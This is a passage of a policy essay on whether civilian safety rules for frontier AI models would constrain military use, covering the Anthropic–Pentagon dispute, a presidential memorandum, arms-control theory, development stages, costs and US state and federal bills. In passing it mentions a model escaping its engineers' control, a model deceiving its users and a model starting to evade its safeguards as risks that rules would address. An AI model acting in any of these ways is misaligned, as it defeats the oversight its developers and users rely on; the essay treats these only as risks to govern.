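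However, the dispute is a poor test of whether the military would accept ordinary safety regulation. Anthropic restricted what the armed forces could do with Claude, whereas a rule that developers must test their models for dangerous abilities or protect them from theft would not limit a commander's choice of operations. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and even in February Hegseth called the concerns behind them understandable. He objected to a private company having a veto, and that objection would not apply in the same way to an act of Congress.

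### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, after the dispute with Anthropic began. He told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay", and to adapt commercial or open-source AI. Agencies may customise models or develop their own where a commercial product does not meet their security or mission needs.

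Trump also gave agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI so that they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers, "closing the capability gap" between what the public and national-security staff can use. In this passage the public has the better tools, whereas the Cold War weapons complex did not need to catch up with what an electricity company could buy.

The White House memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. In the California case, Anthropic showed that it had no technical power to do these things to a delivered copy of Claude. But "prevent use" might also cover contractual prohibitions, and the January strategy leaves little doubt that the Pentagon wants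 to eliminate them.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, as far as the law permits, but can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's main principles to become contract requirements and advises suppliers to watch for the details (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The one-year exceptions suggest that the White House did not expect every supplier to be replaceable within a few months.

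Civil-liberties campaigners worry about what happens when suppliers can no longer refuse particular uses of their AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump supports constitutional rights and privacy laws in words only. The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance, but this does not answer Amodei's objection that some dangerous surveillance is lawful.

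The control clause could also limit a future civilian regulator. If the regulator found a serious fault in a frontier model and ordered its developer to withdraw it, the developer could stop serving civilian customers. But under the terms the White House wants, it could not withdraw the military's copies without the government's approval. Copies already in service would have a sort of national-security exemption, created by contract instead of by Congress. A later statute could override it, since the memorandum applies only as far as the law allows.

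### Where the race-critical work is done

The January strategy and Memorandum 11 give unusually direct evidence of which work officials think the AI race depends on. Hegseth wrote that commercial innovation was driving the race, and he listed private capital and American skill in building models among the country's main advantages. Trump wants agencies to help companies protect their models and data centres, with technical support like that given to arms manufacturers. The government is treating the training of frontier models as critical to the race, even though companies do it mostly for civilian customers.

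During the Cold War, the government made plutonium in its own reactors. The Pentagon has no comparable source of frontier AI models. If a rule stopped American companies from training new ones for a year, the military could keep and adapt its existing copies, but it would have no better American model to adapt. This is the best support so far for the claim that AI lacks the separation that allowed strict rules for power stations without hindering weapons work.

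But a year without training is an extreme case. Most rules would delay developers far less, and the military has been slow to use existing models. A rule that added a month to training would matter little to an office that waited nearly nine months for ChatGPT. It could matter more in cybersecurity, where a new model can find weaknesses that older ones missed, and agencies seem to have begun using Mythos within weeks of its announcement.

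The work that is critical to the AI race also goes well beyond training models. Hegseth said no other military could copy the US military's two decades of operational data. A frontier model's usefulness in war also depends on secure computers, specialised weapons software and soldiers who know how to use them. The government controls these directly, so Congress could exempt them from civilian rules as easily as it exempted bomb plants in 1954. Some of the plans are in classified annexes, and outsiders cannot tell how much the government is developing on its own.

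### Chinese armed forces and commercial models

The American and Chinese militaries both use commercial AI models. If only the American military depended on them, civilian rules might handicap it against a rival whose weapons developers worked separately. Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT on Meta's Llama 2 by 2024, and they have since turned to Chinese models. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that used AI from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. In October Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek.

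Tenders and prototypes show what the Chinese military wants, which may be quite different from what its soldiers use. Similarly, the Pentagon announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil long before users could access it. Still, the evidence suggests that both countries are trying to use civilian developers' work in their armed forces. If so, a rule that slowed Chinese developers would also slow part of the Chinese military's AI supply, just as an American rule would affect the Pentagon.

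China's existing rules do not seem to have this effect, because they cover only products for the public. A company can presumably offer the army a model that it has not been allowed to release publicly. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the army can run its own copies without the company's permission. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could hardly arise over such a model, because the developer could withhold only the next version.

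American companies may also be helping Chinese developers without meaning to. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Trump had already told agencies in Memorandum 11 to help American companies resist distillation. People familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one of several reasons for the developers' progress.

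If distillation matters as much as American officials believe, it complicates the race argument, because Chinese developers can learn from an American model only once they have access to it. A safety rule that delayed public release but let the American military use the model in the meantime would cost American companies some sales, but it could also delay Chinese developers and their military customers. A rule that delayed training would not have this advantage, because the Pentagon would have to wait too.

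## Which parts of an AI model's development and use can be separated

The Pentagon relies on commercial developers for frontier models, but it gets slightly different products from the public. ChatGPT Mil runs on separate computers approved for sensitive government data, and Claude Gov refuses fewer requests that involve classified material. But both appear to share most of their training with the commercial versions. Whether a civilian safety rule would affect the armed forces therefore depends on which stage of a model's development or use it governs.

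### Distinguishability and integration

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared 24 military technologies to work out why rival states manage to limit some but not others. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), an account of their Stanford talk, explains that arms control is difficult because states that sign an agreement need enough information about each other to catch cheating, but don't want to reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

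Distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, affects how easily cheating can be detected. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by a technology's physical appearance, how differently people develop it for the two purposes, how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one to the other. Battleships are highly distinguishable. Their guns and armour were so hard to hide that the naval powers limited their fleets in 1922 without inspecting one another's shipyards. Military and civilian uses of biotechnology are much harder to tell apart. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. An inspector would have to look closely to find out which.

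Integration, meaning how deeply both the economy and the armed forces depend on a technology, affects how many secrets inspections reveal. It increases as a technology gains more uses and becomes cheaper to adopt. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But an inspector who checks that a drone factory makes no armed drones might also learn how the country builds its other military drones, as well as trade secrets about the commercial ones.

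Long-range missiles became easier to limit by agreement during the Cold War. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on these missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so Washington wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart, so Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries signed agreements limiting missiles.

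Satellites and other spacecraft became harder to regulate. Between 1978 and 1989, negotiators tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators often asked for the ban to include the Space Shuttle. Close inspections might have settled doubts about what a spacecraft was for, but by then the armed forces used satellites for so many purposes that American officials thought inspectors would learn far too much.

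Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest case. Inspectors have to look closely to tell a weapon from a civilian product, but the closer they look, the more unrelated secrets they see. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place five technologies in it, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. States reached almost no agreements on them, and the main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no standing system for checking compliance.

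Politics also contributed to some of these failures. Daley mentions disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls in the talks about checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and relations between Washington and Moscow were poor during much of the anti-satellite talks. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that the technology made agreement harder.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nobody has a comparable test for AI. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, but their methods don't yet convince every expert. Even a perfect method might not help much, because a general-purpose model has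 no single purpose to discover.

Vaynman and Volpe also class the military and civilian uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, because fuel and bomb production overlap. Countries accepted inspectors anyway because nuclear technology has few uses, so the inspectors could learn little about anything else. On these two measures, AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in its integration. That integration changes the comparison with the Cold War, when the government had its own bomb plants to exempt from civilian rules. The equivalent for AI would be models, or stages of making them, that the armed forces do not share with civilians.

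### What changes inside one country

A government that regulates its own companies has some advantages over one that negotiates with a rival. It can send inspectors with security clearances, so the secrets they see need not leave the country, though someone could still leak or steal them. It also doesn't need to tell military from civilian work unless the law treats them differently. If every large data centre must protect its models from theft, the regulator need not know who the customers are. But if military work is exempt, the difficulty of telling them apart matters again, because a company could describe ordinary commercial training as defence work.

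At home, the main danger of high integration is that a rule for companies will also interfere with work the armed forces need, rather than that inspectors will see too much. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. If a regulator closed such a cluster because a commercial training run looked dangerous, it might also stop a military project on the same machines.

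### Two views of how much is shared

Alan Hickey of OpenAI applied Vaynman and Volpe's measures to general-purpose models in *The GPT Dilemma*. He treated these models as highly integrated and asked how distinguishable they were at different points:

| Part of the process | Hickey's rating of distinguishability |
|---|---|
| Model inputs | Very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power |
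| Model capabilities | Falls as models become more general and learn more about sensitive subjects |
| Uses | High when the model is part of military hardware, medium for software |
| Deployment | Higher if armed forces use specialised models, lower if civilian advances carry over |

Hickey illustrates the problem of generality with Aegis, an American missile-defence system. Its narrower software can help stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly at most other tasks. He writes that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment because it would be of little use against Russian missiles. A country that put a general-purpose model in charge of its defences could not signal such limited intentions, because the model might be able to stop other missiles too.

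He thought military and civilian models could differ for some uses. A drone, for example, can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre or carry enough computing power to run a frontier model itself. But he expected models for scientific, engineering and military research to be similar, and was unsure about military planning.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ali Dasdan calls civilian and military AI research and development "completely inseparable", because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both. On this view they are "identical technologies with different deployment contexts", and a government can't restrict one while permitting the other.

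The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. OpenAI told Tucker that ChatGPT is a poor fit for combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power, and the Pentagon is testing other tools for that work. This is largely what Hickey predicted. But his 2024 view that the military made very limited use of general-purpose models is out of date. Maven reportedly ran Claude during the Iran war, and more than 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War. Most of them probably use it for office work, so the figure shows how widely the models have spread but not how much the military's fighting power depends on them.

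Dasdan is right that armed forces and companies use the same models, but "completely" overstates the overlap, because Claude Gov and ChatGPT Mil differ from the commercial products in ways that matter to safety rules. The phrase "different deployment contexts" also covers many differences, including who may use a model, which requests it refuses and whose computers it runs on. The claim that military and civilian AI can't be separated is most convincing for the early stages, when a developer is creating the model's general abilities.

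### Chips and data centres

Developers train and run frontier models on thousands of advanced chips in large data centres. Companies and armed forces want the same chips for this work, from the same few factories, and may rent space in the same data centres. Battlefield equipment is easier to separate. Hickey points out that it has to be durable, secure and reliable more than fast, so it can often use older types of chip.

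Governments can separate military and civilian data centres more easily than military and civilian chip factories. The Pentagon could build or rent a data centre solely for defence, with its own guards and network, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had its own reactors. A civilian rule about how companies run their data centres would then not affect it. But a limit on the production of advanced chips would reduce the supply for everyone, including the military, unless the government built its own chip factories or bought its chips before other customers.

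A defence-only centre large enough to train a frontier model would be expensive. A commercial developer can sell its spare capacity after a training run ends. A defence-only centre would have fewer uses for its machines, and its chips would lose value as newer ones came out.

At present the military variants don't need this arrangement, because the developers have already trained the models on commercial machines. The armed forces need secure computers to run their own copies, which is a much smaller task than training them. A civilian rule that stopped a developer from using a large cluster could therefore also delay the next military variant, even if the Pentagon owned every computer that would run it.

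### Pretraining

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and code, adjusting the model's weights slightly in response to each error. The model learns grammar, facts, programming and a good deal about how to solve problems, most of which is as useful to an intelligence analyst as to a bank.

Anthropic's two most capable products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, come from a single pretraining run, so a rule on that run would affect both. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

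The evidence is less clear for the military variants, but the companies probably did not pretrain them from scratch. Anthropic calls Claude Gov "custom", and a defence official told Tucker that the developers had engineered ChatGPT Mil to be "separate from the commercial model". Either description could mean that the company pretrained a second model, but the official was explaining why sensitive data could not go into the commercial system, and the preparation Tucker describes consists mainly of providing computers, managing users and testing security. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* also calls ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government custom variants of the commercial products.

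A safety rule for pretraining would therefore also affect the armed forces. For example, a regulator might tell developers to leave detailed research on dangerous viruses out of the training data. An army laboratory working on defences against those viruses would then get a model that was less capable in that field. The developer might later train the model on some of the missing material for the laboratory, but the result might not be as good as if the material had been included in pretraining.

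To avoid this, the government would have to pay for a second model used only for defence. This is technically possible, but the government would need the chips, the data and people who know how to train frontier models, most of whom work for the companies.

### The cost of a second frontier model

There are few reliable figures for the costs of developing and adapting a model, so any comparison rests partly on assumptions. Dasdan writes that developing a frontier model costs "hundreds of millions" of dollars, but gives no source. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the cost of adaptation when they announced Claude Gov and ChatGPT for the military. Hickey says only that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, is considerably cheaper than pretraining.

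Suppose a frontier model costs $500 million to develop, which is within Dasdan's range. The computing needed for training is roughly:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

If the developer adapts an existing model, the number of weights stays the same, so the amount of computing depends on how much text the model is trained on. Suppose the developer used 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and uses 20 billion tokens of military material in adaptation, a thousandth as much. Even if the whole $500 million had been spent on computing for pretraining, the computing for adaptation would cost about $500,000.

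The actual cost would be higher, because staff have to prepare the data, test the result and install it on secure machines. Some later training also uses much more computing, because the model makes many attempts at each task and learns from the ones that succeed. If adaptation took a tenth as much computing as pretraining, the computing would cost $50 million.

A cautious comparison can use a much higher figure. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million for each developer, and they covered more than adapting a model. Suppose adapting, testing and hosting a military variant took that entire amount:

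| Cost | Adapt a commercial model | Train a second model for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the basic model | No extra cost | $500 million |
| Adapt, test and host it | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $200 million | $700 million |

In this example, the defence-only model costs three and a half times as much as the adapted civilian model. If adapting, testing and hosting cost only $10 million, it would cost 51 times as much. The gap is $500 million either way, because both models need military training, tests and secure computers. A developer might narrow the gap by charging the Pentagon for part of the original development, but civilian customers would still pay for most of that development.

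On these figures, the government could afford a separate model. The Defense Department's recovery from the *Challenger* disaster cost an average of about $1.3 billion a year before adjusting for inflation, nearly twice the $700 million in the example. But $500 million may be far too low for a current frontier model, especially after adding salaries and failed experiments. At $5 billion, a new defence-only model each year would cost about four times as much annually as the *Challenger* recovery did.

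Keeping a defence-only developer's models up to date might be harder than paying for them, because commercial developers replace theirs every few months. Hickey notes that Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of computer chips, earned up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military and NASA, whereas the frontier AI developers earn most of theirs from civilians. A defence-only developer would have to match them without those civilian customers, or officers would soon ask for the commercial model again.

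Civilian rules would also affect the armed forces less if they had a separate model. If a regulator paused large commercial training runs, an exempt defence laboratory could carry on, as Hanford did while companies waited for reactor licences. The division that Dasdan considers impossible is therefore possible at this stage, but the government would have to spend a lot and probably accept a worse model. The laboratory would also create the same dangers as a commercial one if its model escaped control or someone stole it.

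### Later training

After pretraining, developers train the model on smaller sets of examples and on graded attempts at tasks. This turns a system that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Armed forces and civilians both need most of this training, since a logistics officer and an accountant each want a model that understands the question and doesn't invent figures.

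Developers can then add training for particular customers. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic says that Claude Gov refuses less often than its other models when it encounters classified information, and that it is better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, using languages that matter to national security, and interpreting cybersecurity data for intelligence analysis. The company also says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models.

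A model's purpose is easier to see in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Pretraining text is so broad that an inspector could learn little about the customer from it. But if a developer fine-tunes a model on satellite images of missile launchers, the images suggest a military use. Civilian training data does not rule out military use, because a government could buy a model that the developer had trained on ordinary shipping records and use it to supply troops.

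A developer can divide later training fairly cheaply by copying the weights and training the copy separately. Suppose a law required every commercial model to refuse detailed questions about nerve agents, but exempted military ones. The developer could train a copy to answer such questions for an army's chemical-defence unit. It would then have to protect that copy more carefully and test it again, because changing one kind of refusal can affect others.

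An army would have little reason to want a version of a model without the training needed to meet a reliability rule, such as a requirement that developers show the model does not deceive its users. A deceptive model would be as dangerous to a commander as to a company. The army would be more likely to object to the time the tests took, given the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models.

### Usage safeguards

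Developers also limit what customers can do with a finished model. They can train the model to refuse some requests, add filters that check requests and answers, and decide who gets access. The filters and access rules are the easiest to change because the developer doesn't have to alter the model's weights.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of safeguards that differ between users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in collaboration with the US government.

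The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both cost $8 per million tokens that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model produces. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now use Mythos if they pass Anthropic's checks. Keeping two sets of safeguards therefore adds nothing to the listed price, though Anthropic has to pay people to check applicants and maintain the filters.

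Safeguards can make a model less useful even for harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks done by typing commands to a computer. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An army that had to use Fable instead of Mythos would suffer the same loss.

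Anthropic separates these two products by the risk of a task and how far it trusts the customer, not by military and civilian use. For example, a biomedical researcher may qualify for Mythos, while a soldier who fills in travel forms doesn't need it. This avoids some of the problem of distinguishability, because Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether a cyberdefender's work is civilian or military before granting access.

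OpenAI has chosen to keep more safeguards in its military products. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms for classified work. OpenAI runs the filters itself and can update them. It refuses to supply models without safety training or with "guardrails off", and it won't put its models on devices in the field, where they might control weapons. The company says that some competitors have removed safeguards for national-security customers and relied mainly on written policies.

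OpenAI had an interest in making this comparison, which it published just after winning a contract that Anthropic had lost. But the two companies' choices suggest that whether military and public users get different safeguards is mostly a matter of policy. A developer can give the armed forces looser filters, the same filters or none. If lawmakers required strict filters only for the public, the military version would not change unless the developer chose to use them there too.

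### Hosting

Hosting means running the finished model on particular computers and controlling who can reach it. The military variants are most clearly separate from the commercial products in how they are hosted. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT that runs on approved government cloud computers. Data from GenAI.mil stays there, and OpenAI does not use it to train its commercial models.

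According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government are approved at Impact Level 5, a security standard that covers sensitive but unclassified information. Claude Gov can also run on top-secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

A former defence official who had helped test such models described the separation process to Tucker as "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026 and ran nearly two months past the early-July date an OpenAI official had expected.

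A model hosted for the military can still use commercial services. When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, it said that Gemini for Government checks its answers against Google Search. If Google changed its search service to comply with a civilian rule, the military version could change too, though its users might not notice.

A rule for civilian hosting would usually not apply inside the government's system. A law could require companies to keep records of suspicious requests from the public without giving them access to an army's requests. Control is harder to separate when the developer stays involved. OpenAI says that its cleared staff remain "in the loop" on classified work and that it can update its filters there, whereas Anthropic cannot alter a copy of Claude after delivery. A safety rule that bound OpenAI's staff might therefore also apply to their work on the military system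 unless the law exempted it.

### Application

An application is the tool that someone builds around a model, including its instructions, data and any equipment it controls. Companies and armed forces can use the same model in different applications, so a rule about hospital software need not affect the army.

The distinction is fairly clear for military hardware. A missile launcher has few civilian uses, whatever software it contains. CISAC's account of Vaynman and Volpe's talk suggests that governments may do better to consider how AI changes existing weapons than to try to control the models. Hickey reaches a similar conclusion and favours limits on weapons platforms.

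Office software is much harder to classify. OpenAI suggested military staff might use ChatGPT Mil to reconcile maintenance records, draft transport requirements or plan disaster relief. A supermarket chain or a charity could use the commercial version for similar work. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, but software that helps get fuel to a base can still help an army fight.

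Cybersecurity uses are even harder to separate, because an attack may involve no special hardware. A program that finds a weakness in a bank's network can help the bank repair it or help an intelligence agency break in. The work looks the same until someone decides how to use the result. A rule about the application would have to depend on the user's authority and purpose, and a regulator might have to see secret operations to check either one.

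For most applications, though, a legal division would place little burden on developers, because separate firms already build the civilian and military tools. The EU's AI Act applies its military exclusion at the level of applications. The exclusion works better for a hospital tool than for an agent that looks for software weaknesses, but neither developer has to train a second frontier model.

### Which rules would reach the military variant

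The table assumes that a law exempts military use but that the armed forces adapt a commercial model, as they do now.

| Stage | Example of a civilian safety rule | Would it also reach the military variant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Pause training at clusters with poor security | Yes, if the developer trains the shared model there |
| Pretraining | Leave research on dangerous viruses out of the data | Yes, unless the government pays for a second model |
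| Later training | Train models to refuse questions about nerve agents | Partly; the developer can train a separate copy, but it starts from the shared model |
| Usage safeguards | Filter risky cybersecurity requests from the public | No, unless the developer keeps the same filters for the military |
| Hosting | Keep records of suspicious requests from the public | Usually not, but a rule on the developer's own staff might |
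| Application | Test a hospital tool before patients depend on it | No, unless the armed forces use the same tool |

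## Ways to write binding rules when civilian and military users share a model

A civilian rule on how developers train frontier models also changes the models that the armed forces receive, even if the statute exempts military use. Lawmakers can deal with this in four main ways. They can regulate only the release of models to the public, or regulate developers and let officials waive the rules for national security. They can move the most sensitive work into a government programme. Or they can write rules that impose so little burden that the military needs no exemption.

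### Regulating only public release

Under a release rule, a company can train any model and supply it to the government, but it needs permission to offer the model to the public. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration imposed a similar restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 because it was worried about the model's cybersecurity capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that officials used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The order restricted who could use Fable 5, not how Anthropic trained it, so it did not by itself stop American officials from using it.

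The White House also issued an executive order that June on testing models before release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a voluntary scheme in which some developers share new models with the government so it can check them for threats to national security and cybersecurity. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, leads the work.

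The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps now amount to licensing. Officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it. The White House has not published its framework, so outsiders can't check how it applies to the government's own use.

A release rule works best against misuse by members of the public. If the danger is that an amateur will ask a model how to make a nerve agent, keeping the model from the public removes most of the danger, and letting an army laboratory use it adds little. The rule is also fairly easy to apply because it depends on who receives a model, while the EU's military exclusion depends on the model's purpose.

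The main weakness of a release rule is that a model can do harm before its release. A thief could steal the weights from the developer's computers, or the model could escape the control of the engineers testing it. A release rule also does nothing for soldiers whose copy has a serious fault, just as exemption from launch licensing did not help the Air Force when a bad booster grounded the Shuttle.

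A release rule can also affect the armed forces indirectly. Civilian customers pay for most of the training of frontier models, so a company that has to keep a finished model off the market for a year will have less money to train the next one. A delay of a few weeks would have little effect on the training budget.

### What the current laws and bills exempt

State lawmakers have regulated more than the release of models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. All developers covered by the law must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, and report serious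 safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 has no general exemption for military models. Its computing threshold includes the original training and later fine-tuning, so a military variant of a frontier model also counts as a frontier model. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and on an ordinary reading the Pentagon is a third party. But three clauses limit what the law requires for national-security work.

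The definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Air Force lawfully used a model to plan a strike that killed more than 50 people, the developer would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion is less clear when a model escapes human control while an agency is using it lawfully. A developer could argue that the risk came from federal activity, but a court might find that it came from the model.

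Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. If the Pentagon bought a model and forbade the developer to disclose that the model exists, the developer would not have to publish the usual report, because doing so would break the contract. It would still have to follow its safety framework, unless the contract conflicted with that too. A contract that merely allows "any lawful use" would probably not conflict with most of SB 53.

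A federal agency and its supplier can therefore create an exemption by agreement. Congress created the 1954 exemption for bomb plants, and anyone could read it. A contract for classified work may be secret, so California's attorney general might not know that a company had stopped following part of the law, or why.

SB 53 also lets developers remove information from published documents to protect national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. But the law does not require them to send it to the state.

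New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exclude risks from lawful federal activity and allow the same redactions. They have no clause on federal contracts, and the only outright exceptions are for academic research at universities in New York and for Empire AI, a research consortium in the state.

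The RAISE Act applies to any "person" that trains a frontier model, and it defines a person as a non-governmental body. The Act would therefore cover a company that trained a model for the Pentagon, but not a federal laboratory that trained its own. If a federal contract conflicted with the Act, a court would have to decide whether federal law overrode the Act. The missing contract clause may therefore matter less in practice than it seems to.

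The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the exclusion for lawful federal activity but handles secret work differently. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for national security reasons can postpone the public report until the model's first non-confidential deployment. However, it must send the report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, by the day of the confidential deployment. If it redacts a published document, it must also give the Under Secretary the full version.

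This clause is the most promising because it allows secrecy without waiving the safety tests. The military has good reason to hide from an enemy which models it uses and what their weaknesses are, but a civilian official can still read the test results without publishing them. However, the developer can postpone the public report without anyone's approval, and the report may never appear if the developer never sells the model to civilians.

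*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's contract clause would remain relevant.

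Hashim and colleagues don't mention a military exemption in either MONITOR or SAFE, although their short comparison could easily have left one out. Whether the military is exempt matters much more for these proposals than for SB 53. The armed forces lose little when a law only requires their supplier to publish a report, but if a law lets officials block a model before anyone uses it, those officials can also keep it from the armed forces.

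The two proposals also differ in who would do the testing. MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations, while SAFE uses government staff. Government evaluators could more easily get clearance to examine a classified variant. A private tester would need clearances and its own secure premises, and some military suppliers might want an exemption just to keep private testers out.

An October 2026 Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would apply only to military suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report national-security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days. They would also have to certify every 90 days that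 their information was still accurate.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of national-security work |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Leaves out risks from lawful federal activity, gives way to conflicting federal contracts and allows redactions |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Leaves out the same risks and allows redactions, but has no clause on federal contracts |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Not law | Leaves out the same risks and delays public reports on secret deployments, but the regulator still gets them |
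| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Not law | Puts extra duties on large military suppliers |

The Banks–Gillibrand bill shows that the military does not always want less oversight of its suppliers. Commanders have their own reasons to want to know that someone has stolen a model or that it has started to evade its safeguards. The bill's weakness is that the Pentagon would be both customer and regulator, and would have to enforce the rules against companies whose newest models it wanted within 30 days.

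### A waiver for national security

A waiver is narrower than a general exemption. Under a waiver, the rule applies to the developer's whole business, but a named official can suspend it for a particular military need. Congress took a similar approach to federal sites in the Clean Water Act.

The effect of a waiver depends on how long the military needs for its own checks. Suppose Congress requires a 90-day review before anyone outside the developer can use a new frontier model. The developer submits a finished model on day 0, and releases it to the public on day 90, when the reviewers approve it. The military wants the model in use by day 30. That is stricter than the Pentagon's current deadline of 30 days after public release, which would fall on day 120.

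The military also has to test the model's security and install it. The table shows what happens if this takes 30 days and if it takes 270, about as long as people waited for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

| Arrangement | Public gets the model | Military gets it if its checks take 30 days | Military gets it if its checks take 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiver, and military checks start after approval | Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 360 |
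| No waiver, but military checks run during the review | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 270 |
| Waiver | Day 90 | Day 30 | Day 270 |

If the military has a waiver and finishes its own checks quickly, it meets its target and starts using the model 60 days before the public. Without a waiver, it misses the target by 60 days if it prepares during the review and by 90 if it doesn't. But if its checks take longer than 90 days, a waiver doesn't get it the model any sooner than if it had started those checks when the review began.

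The Pentagon might not need a waiver to start its security tests early. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deployment. If Congress used the same definition in a licensing law, the Pentagon could begin testing on day 0. It would need a waiver only if it had finished its tests and wanted to use the model before the civilian reviewers finished theirs.

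A cyberattack would be the most convincing reason for a waiver. If an enemy was breaking into military networks and the new model could find the weaknesses first, waiting 60 days might be more dangerous than using an unreviewed model. A waiver for routine work, such as filling in travel forms, would be much harder to justify.

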